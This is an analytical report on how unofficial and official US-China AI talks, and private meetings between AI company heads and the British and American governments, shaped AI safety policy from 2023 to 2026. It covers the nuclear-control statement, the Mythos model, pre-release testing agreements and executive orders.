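On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Shanahan told KPBS that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject in unofficial (track two) talks.

A comparison of the texts supports his claim. Months before the summit, Brookings reported that the American and Chinese teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents said almost the same thing in their statement.

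However, the US government had been working on the idea since 2021. Two former officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, describe its history in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. That year, a national commission on AI led by Schmidt recommended that the United States restrict the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, suggested at the White House the same year that the government adopt this as policy. Pentagon officials thought it a strange promise, since nobody planned to do otherwise. McGuire thinks it got into the government's 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

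Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Vaddi says the United States then spent a couple of years trying to get a similar commitment from China. Sullivan (2026) says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. He calls unofficial "track two" talks valuable but no substitute for governments, and does not credit them with producing the joint statement.

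These accounts explain the origin of the American proposal better than Shanahan's does. They explain less about why China accepted it, a decision that track two talks could have influenced. Adler and Evangelista disagree about the ABM Treaty in much the same way, with Adler focusing on Washington and Evangelista on Moscow.

The wording of the 2024 statement is weak evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua position influenced it. The 2022 American policy kept a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which could include the systems that warn of an attack. The 2024 statement, like the Brookings-Tsinghua position, covered only the decision itself. But negotiators who cannot get a broad promise often settle for a narrow one, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

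The little Chinese testimony available points to the official channel. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, attributes the nuclear statement to the Geneva talks in its newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This is surprising because Hass called the Geneva meeting shambolic, and the newsletter does not explain how the talks led to the statement.

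The promise may also have been easy to make, in which case the two countries hardly needed years of quiet dialogue to reach it. A year before Lima, Joe Wang of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, told Breaking Defense that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons. But Sullivan argues that nothing on security is easy to negotiate with China.

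The statement changed little, whoever deserves the credit for it. Vaddi does not call it an agreement, because each government just put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems could still mislead a leader who personally makes the final decision. The statement also put no restrictions on AI companies.

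### The agreements of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI talks for two years. Sullivan told the incoming Trump administration to continue the official talks but found it uninterested. Unofficial talks continued, and in October 2025 the National Committee's group said there was "some urgency" about starting official talks on AI safety. The governments did not announce any for another six months.

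In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Later that month a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. According to the South China Morning Post, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders agreed at the May summit to start an official dialogue.

American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reaches the same conclusion, although its author takes part in the unofficial talks, known as track two, and so had a reason to credit them instead. Those talks had continued throughout the period when the Trump administration was ignoring the subject, so they cannot by themselves explain why it changed its mind, whereas Mythos opened what Kingdon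 calls a policy window.

Track-two talks might still have supplied a proposal. On 12 May, just before the summit, Xiao Qian of the Brookings-Tsinghua group published an article recommending "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to Concordia AI's newsletter. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which was the problem in the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and another round of talks by November. The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

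The wording is close, but many other people had suggested something similar. The Los Angeles Times describes Xi and Wang at Woodside as already in favour of a "red phone" for AI emergencies. A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai proposed incident reporting and crisis communication in the same week as Xiao. Rival powers have used hotlines for decades, so officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

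Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Company leaders called for similar measures in the same week. Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for rapid sharing of incident reports. Bessent had met his Chinese counterpart earlier in the week, so the speeches probably came too late to give him the idea, though the companies could have raised it before then. Amodei and Altman also wanted extensive testing requirements, which the two governments did not agree to. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies could meet such requirements most easily.

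An incident channel may also go unused. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a military crisis line, and the Chinese side did not connect the call.

### Where negotiators and track-two participants disagree

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled 13 people about what an official dialogue on AI safety could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety and took part in unofficial (track two) talks. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

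The former officials and the track-two participants broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought it much less likely to work. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments had already produced a statement. The other was using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which both countries rely on. The track-two participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

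Four topics came out best on feasibility and value combined:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from terrorists and other non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

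The poll is far too small to measure opinion in either group, and Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. Still, the two groups' different experiences could explain their disagreement. Former negotiators have watched China suspend talks after political crises and have seen agreements fail because nobody could enforce them. Track-two participants meet Chinese experts who attend by choice and do not have to commit their government to anything. These participants may know more about what those experts would accept, or they may be mistaking agreement among experts for agreement between governments.

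### Spies, leaks and missing government support

Participants see deniability as the main advantage of unofficial, or track two, talks. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. But it can be hard to know whether a Chinese participant is expressing a personal view or the government's. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than Americans do, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say. They advise organisers to ensure participants understand the limits of one another's influence, to find nonpartisan funders, and to consider publishing a summary afterwards. They warn that officials may see the meetings as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy.

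Both sides worry about spying. The former official in DefenseScoop's report assumes that someone at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans. The official said this is fine because the Americans want to get information across, and an intelligence report would deliver it faster. This reasoning applies to messages about weapons safety but not to company secrets. Some Chinese experts also fear that joint testing of AI models could allow spying, according to Geopolitechs, because the testers might need access to a model's code and training data.

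Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, sees the flow of information as a reason to hold official talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she says such talks let Washington see where China's AI is heading, and asks how else Americans would learn about its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may reassure sceptics in Washington, but it would confirm the fears of those Chinese experts.

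Participants can also accidentally give away useful knowledge, because some safety techniques make models more capable. IAPS gives the example of training a model on human feedback, which makes it easier to control and also more useful to its owner, including a rival's military. It is less clear whether revealing how advanced each country's AI is would intensify the race between them. IAPS cites one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

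Singer, who convenes track-two talks, suggests that in official talks the two countries could discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. They should not, in his view, reveal the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge they feed into models. He wants the US government to consult AI companies about what can be shared, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

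Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration has engaged with track two talks less than earlier administrations. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks that include AI, said that unofficial dialogues can gain time and prepare for official ones but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Critics of official talks worry that China would use long negotiations to avoid changing anything. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want to talk without acting, but thinks they can still cooperate on dangers that threaten them both.

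Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither government has institutions that bring together the ability to test models, authority over national security and the means to coordinate diplomacy. A proposal from unofficial talks could therefore win a minister's support in each capital and still have no office able to carry it out.

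## How catastrophic AI risk reached British and American governments in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the British and American governments began planning for AI disasters, soon after their leaders met privately with the heads of the main AI companies. Both governments published a good deal before and after those meetings, so the meetings' effect is easier to check than that of the closed talks between the United States and China.

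### Britain before the meeting

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government white paper published on 29 March 2023, proposed no new laws at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. A box on risk assessment said that a central unit would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, and gave biosecurity and the existential risks of artificial general intelligence as two examples. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, and artificial general intelligence means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

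Catastrophic risk was therefore already in British policy, though far down the list, eight weeks before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the company heads. A researcher at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, welcomed the passage and looked forward to advising the government on it.

The UK government had also announced an AI taskforce in March, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. Safety was one of its purposes, but the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* put more emphasis on economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" British capability. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired a government research agency, was already advising ministers on the taskforce. The Government Office for Science began consulting experts on the future of the most capable models the same month.

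Public alarm was also growing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technique behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 18 May Sunak promised "guardrails". LBC's *'Guardrails' will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentioned only the threats to jobs and from disinformation.

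### Downing Street, 24 May 2023

Six days later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day, describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies agreed to work closely with the taskforce. Because the statement was joint, it does not show who wanted to include the word "existential".

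The fullest account of the meeting, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), suggests that Sunak raised the subject. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that the group first talked politely about economic opportunities. Sunak then surprised his visitors, they said, by asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

The dates are a problem because the declaration's organisers did not publish it, a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, until 30 May. The next day, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The three men may have signed early, and somebody may have shown Sunak the text. Alternatively, TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations. If their account is right, a public campaign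 was already shaping what the participants discussed in private.

### From the meeting to Bletchley Park

Ministers then talked about catastrophe much more often. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking then about the extinction statement. On 12 June Sunak told a London technology conference that the pioneers of AI were warning about "the most extreme risks of all".

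The next week Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, an investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* in April that a race to build "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. The article was public, so Sunak could have learned of this concern without a private meeting.

Hogarth changed what the taskforce did. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its change of name from the Foundation Model Taskforce and described its mission as evaluating risk from the most capable models. The report gave cyberattacks and biology as examples and barely mentioned public services. When Hogarth arrived, his department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later he had a team and a seven-member advisory board that included Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano,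 who had run a safety team at OpenAI. None of the board members then worked for a company building frontier models. The taskforce's partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

This looks more like Haas's epistemic community than a company lobby. Many of the new advisers had worried about catastrophic risk for years, and they could have changed the government's language even without the company heads. But the two groups overlapped. In July a think tank presented a paper on regulating frontier models to the Prime Minister's AI advisers, and some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper discussed licensing the most powerful models, a policy Britain did not adopt.

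Between March and October, the UK government mostly changed how much attention it gave to the risk, while its estimate of the danger hardly changed. In October, according to City A.M.'s *No10*, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI but called one highly unlikely, which is close to the white paper's "low probability". The review panel thanked in the government's companion paper, *Frontier AI*, included a Google DeepMind researcher and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist sceptical of such fears.

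By then Sunak wanted other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. He largely succeeded. The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, alongside bias and privacy. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, 28 countries signed it, including China and the United States. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill noted complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus.

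Clifford, who had helped organise the summit, gave MPs a different reason for it a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that developers would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they released in 2024. He thought the risk from existing models was relatively low, but said that nobody, including the developers, could predict what the new ones would be able to do. This is a sensible reason to hold a summit quickly, although Clifford was explaining his own project after it had gone well.

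### What the companies would not hand over

The private talks had a clearer effect on the remedy. In his June speech, Sunak announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled what it meant.

The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it. With the weights, government researchers could study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft, and because other governments would expect the same access if one received it. Officials withdrew the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window, and some privately said that asking had been a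 mistake.

The companies conceded a smaller point and agreed not to log the tests. British officials had worried that a company watching the tests could alter a model to hide its faults. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers asked about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous one.

This arrangement expanded at Bletchley, where, according to Clifford, nine companies agreed to work with a group of friendly governments to test their next models for extreme risks before release. He told the MPs that companies could not do this alone because they lacked secret information about the worst threats and because every month of testing delayed a product. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that the announcement gave few details, and no law required the companies to keep to the agreement.

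Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It often did not disclose the results or whether the companies had acted on them. TIME observes that the institute could look like a publicly funded helper for companies worth billions, but the institute's staff believe that a government without its own testers would have no say at all. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, admitted that under a voluntary arrangement it was hard not to want to stay on good terms with the companies.

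### The American promises of July 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. In its summary of the meeting, the White House said the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. The summary covers risks to individuals, society and national security but does not mention extinction. The administration's existing AI policy dealt mainly with matters such as discrimination and privacy.

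On 21 July those companies and three others, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, signed eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the White House. They promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release. The tests would cover whether a model could make biological or chemical weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The companies also promised to guard their model weights, share information about risks, and study bias and privacy.

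Some of this required little new effort from the companies. OpenAI had already spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, as Clifford told the MPs. In May, Altman had asked the Senate for a much stronger measure, a federal agency to license powerful models, but did not get it. Harris also addressed the wider agenda in a speech while she was in London for the Bletchley summit, urging attention to harms that AI was already causing, as Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted.

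### How biological risk reached the executive order

Biological weapons are the subject on which private briefings most plausibly changed American policy. In February 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to find out whether its models could help someone misuse biology. Rocco Casagrande, who ran the consultancy, later described the work for one of the Senate's closed forums on AI.

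*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes several dozen questions that Casagrande's team wrote about knowledge an attacker might lack. The team asked the models each question at least ten times, because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once. Versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier did much worse, which suggested that the danger was growing quickly.

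Casagrande acknowledged that these tests could not establish whether a model was more useful than a search engine or a library. A preliminary experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared teams that planned an imaginary attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did better on the practical side of the plan but not significantly so on the science. RAND's published results, released in January 2024, showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Officials were therefore acting mainly on a forecast about future models.

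Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Casagrande had briefed White House officials on that forecast in the spring of 2023, bringing a box of test tubes to illustrate the threat. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that his company had shown its findings to government officials, who found them disquieting.

Anthropic paid for the tests, which gave both men a conflict of interest. Anthropic might benefit from strict rules, and Gryphon from more such work. But Anthropic was telling the government that its own product was becoming dangerous, and officials had biologists who could judge whether an answer was right. In the terms of the cheap-talk literature, the warning was closer to the pianist's performance than to an unverifiable claim.

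On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used, and to report the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also called for a study of AI and biological weapons, and led to the DNA-screening rule for federally funded scientists.

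The order's wording resembles that of the July commitments, in which the companies promised to look for ways models could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. The order defines the models it covers partly by whether they could lower "the barrier of entry" for non-experts. But the White House had helped write the July text, so its officials may have reused their own phrase.

Concern about biological risk also reached the White House in other ways. The health department had drafted stricter guidance on DNA screening in April 2022, ten months before Gryphon began its tests. Also in 2022, a team of chemists published a warning that software for designing medicines could design poisons, and in July 2023 two senators introduced a bill on AI and biosecurity. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added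 to the President's worries. The briefings explain why the order connected biological weapons with chatbots better than they explain its policy on DNA screening, which was already being developed.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

The companies' promises in July 2023 included setting up or joining a body that would develop shared safety standards. Five days later, four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum, an expert group. Only companies that build frontier models can join, and the members fund it. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders and several philanthropists, including Eric Schmidt, also set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

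The Forum publishes guidance on testing models, protecting weights and managing risk, along with summaries of what its members agree on. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

The Forum and the British government used similar vocabulary from the start. When the Forum began, it defined frontier models as ones that exceed the most advanced existing models and can perform "a wide variety of tasks". The Government Office for Science used the same phrase in its definition that autumn, but also included models that only match the most advanced ones. The July paper on regulation had already made "frontier AI" a policy term, so the Forum may have spread the idea without inventing it.

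In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out in a published plan which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would tell when a model was approaching them, and what it would then do. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own limits. All six members of the Forum signed, as did companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

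Anthropic had published a plan of this kind in September 2023, with help from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that was also a partner of the British taskforce. The British government recommended the approach to other companies before Bletchley, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions before Seoul.

The Forum's main guidance on such plans came out in November 2024, six months after Seoul, so it can't have shaped the commitments, but it could still influence what they meant in practice. The Seoul text left each company to choose its own limits, and the Forum's members then worked out together what a reasonable plan should contain. A company that helps define good practice has an interest in a definition it can meet, though it may also know better than anyone else which tests work.

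### What remained in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A draft rule that would have made reporting by AI companies permanent never took effect. That June the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests models.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that Trump's order to replace the DNA-screening rule kept the screening requirement for federally funded scientists. His AI plan of July 2025 called for ways to enforce it. The centre had itself lobbied for this. But the replacement was late, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that at times nobody at the White House had worked solely on biosecurity. By then Washington was more concerned about hacking, and Trump had signed an order on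 it in June 2026, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes.

Some of these ideas survive in a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish plans much like those promised at Seoul, and it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order.

Britain kept its AI Safety Institute, but in February 2025 the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported the change together with an agreement for Anthropic to help modernise public services. The institute still relies on voluntary agreements, and their weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and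 OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Access resumed in October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was cautious about how long the access would last, saying, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

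### The four tests in each country

Existential risk was already on the British government's agenda when three company heads met Sunak in May 2023. The white paper had included it in March, and ministers had funded the taskforce in April. The meeting may have moved the risk up the agenda, but the extinction statement came out six days later, so the effects of the two cannot be separated by their dates. In TIME's account, Sunak raised the risk and his visitors were surprised, which suggests that the public campaign had more influence.

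All the tests indicate that private talks shaped the promise of access to the models. The promise followed the meeting, officials negotiated its wording with the companies, and TIME's reporting explains how the request for weights disappeared. No rival explanation accounts for the promise itself. The companies benefited by avoiding both handing over their weights and any new law. But the episode is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because Britain also gained testers who did not work for the companies, and security was a respectable reason to leave the weights with them.

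In the United States, there is little evidence that the meeting of 4 May influenced policy, since its official summary was general and the administration was already working on AI. The July commitments are strong evidence that companies helped write policy, because they negotiated and signed the text, although the White House had called them in. The timing of the Gryphon briefings is consistent with their having influenced the executive order, and so, less securely, is the order's text. The testimony about their effect is weaker, because the remark that officials found the results disquieting comes from Amodei, whose company paid for the work. Determining how much of the order's material on biology would have been included without the briefings would require its early drafts or a candid account from one of the officials who wrote them.

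## Company leaders' private dealings with the White House in 2026

Donald Trump's administration began 2026 with little interest in regulating AI. By the end of September it had signed an order on testing new models, drafted another that would create a regulator, and published an accord with six companies. Company leaders tried to influence all three in private. Reporters reconstructed many of the conversations within days, mostly from anonymous officials and executives. These accounts are more recent than the archives on nuclear policy but much harder to check.

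### Anthropic's warning about Mythos, April

In the week of 7 April, Anthropic gave about 40 technology companies access to its model Mythos. It said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, so it kept the model from the general public. Azhar reported in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* that the company had briefed senior US officials on the model's abilities before releasing it.

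On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came, most of them already in Washington for other meetings. Bessent and Powell passed on an AI company's warning about the hacking risks from Mythos and similar models, and urged the executives to defend their banks' systems.

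The government already knew of the subject before the bankers' meeting made it urgent. A Treasury spokesman told CBS News that the White House already had a task force working on AI security with several agencies and with industry (*Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*). Anthropic's earlier briefings are a more likely cause of the government's interest. Bessent testified to Congress in September that his work on AI safety began with the release of Mythos.

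The banks may also have influenced Bessent. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. This is only partly a rival explanation, because advanced models had heightened the banks' fears.

Anthropic got a hearing despite its poor relations with the administration. Shortly before Mythos came out, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Its warning was persuasive because officials and the companies with access could see for themselves whether the model found real flaws, and because Anthropic was giving up sales by holding the model back. But the company filed confidentially for a stock market flotation on 1 June, so it also had investors to impress.

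Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision. But Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, listed it among the steps the government was taking and said Anthropic was holding the model back until officials had everything sorted out, according to the Turkish report *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü* (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026). If officials had asked for the delay, it would be weaker evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning.

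The warning changed what the government was considering. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) attributes the President's later order on testing models partly to Mythos and contrasts it with his earlier hands-off approach. In May a group of Republican politicians also asked Trump to require government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. That month Google and Microsoft agreed to give a Commerce Department centre early access to their models, though the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days.

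### The order on testing models, May and June

Officials had been discussing pre-release tests of AI models since at least the spring. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early, unsigned draft would have made the tests compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By the third week of May, the proposed tests were voluntary. Developers would give agencies access to their most capable models up to 90 days before public release, so the government could look for dangerous abilities and help banks and hospitals repair their software first. Some companies asked for 14 days instead.

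The White House planned a signing ceremony for Thursday 21 May and invited the heads of the big technology companies. Trump called it off hours beforehand, when some guests were already travelling. He told reporters he did not like parts of the order and thought it could be a "blocker" to a technology in which the United States was leading China.

The reports agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the President's council of science advisers. Three officials had briefed him on the order earlier in the week, and he had told them he could live with it, although he wanted a shorter period of access. Mint, retelling a *Washington Post* report, describes the objections he then raised and how officials answered them:

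- Sacks said companies would feel obliged to wait for the government's clearance, whatever the order said about being voluntary. The draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.
- He feared that reviews would delay even small updates to existing models. Officials replied that the order covered only new frontier models.
- He warned that a later administration could use the system more harshly. Officials pointed out that a later president could write a new order anyway.
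- He thought delay would help China. Some officials thought China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure if nobody had examined them first.

Sacks made the stronger case on the first argument, since companies that depend on a government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. His third argument was weaker, although toughening an existing testing system would be easier than building a new one.

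Accounts conflict on whether company heads also stopped the order. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had joined Sacks in persuading the White House against it, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office. The *Post* gave a similar account, citing three people. Musk called it false, saying he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to the President only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

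The two denials concern when the calls took place, which telephone records could settle. Until somebody publishes those records, neither version deserves much confidence, because Musk and Zuckerberg had reason to avoid blame for stopping a safety measure, and officials embarrassed by the cancellation had reason to blame powerful outsiders. The evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is much stronger. He changed his position on Wednesday night, called on Thursday morning, and made an argument about China that Trump repeated to reporters.

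The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a government official said that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space" and suggested that the trouble might stem from chief executives' egos.

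Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June without a ceremony. It lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

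The companies may have gained less than 60 days when the period dropped from 90 days to 30, a change that Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis, calls the most significant. The two periods end at different points. According to reports, the draft counted the 90 days back from public release. The signed order counts its 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive a model before the public does. If those partners had a model for 60 days first, the government could still see it 90 days before the public.

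The starting point is also uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the May draft asked for models between 14 and 90 days before release. If that report is correct, the draft already allowed for the companies' number.

Sacks may also have received too much credit for the final wording. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing a source who spoke to Axios, says he and an official at the National Economic Council secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the ban on compulsory licensing. But the draft that Trump refused to sign was already voluntary, and its sentence ruling out licensing differed from the signed version only by the word "AI". Sacks's call on 21 May therefore did not produce either provision, though he could have won them earlier in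 the spring.

The day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Bessent that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was a tighter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). That seems to conflict with the reports of a 90-day access period, and ITPro had reported before the planned ceremony that the clearinghouse deadline was already 30 days. Bessent may have confused the clearinghouse deadline with the access period, since both involved the figures 90 and 30. Warner remembered a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary", which does not match the May text, so he may have seen the earlier, compulsory version.

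The private calls delayed the order by 12 days and probably shortened the government's access. They did not remove testing from the agenda, and the companies that wanted 14 days did not get them.

### A regulator for AI, July and August

The government still used its compulsory powers after the voluntary order. Later in June it placed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at officials' request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. In July Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Silicon Valley leaders had complained about these improvised interventions, and that officials were considering an independent regulator partly in response.

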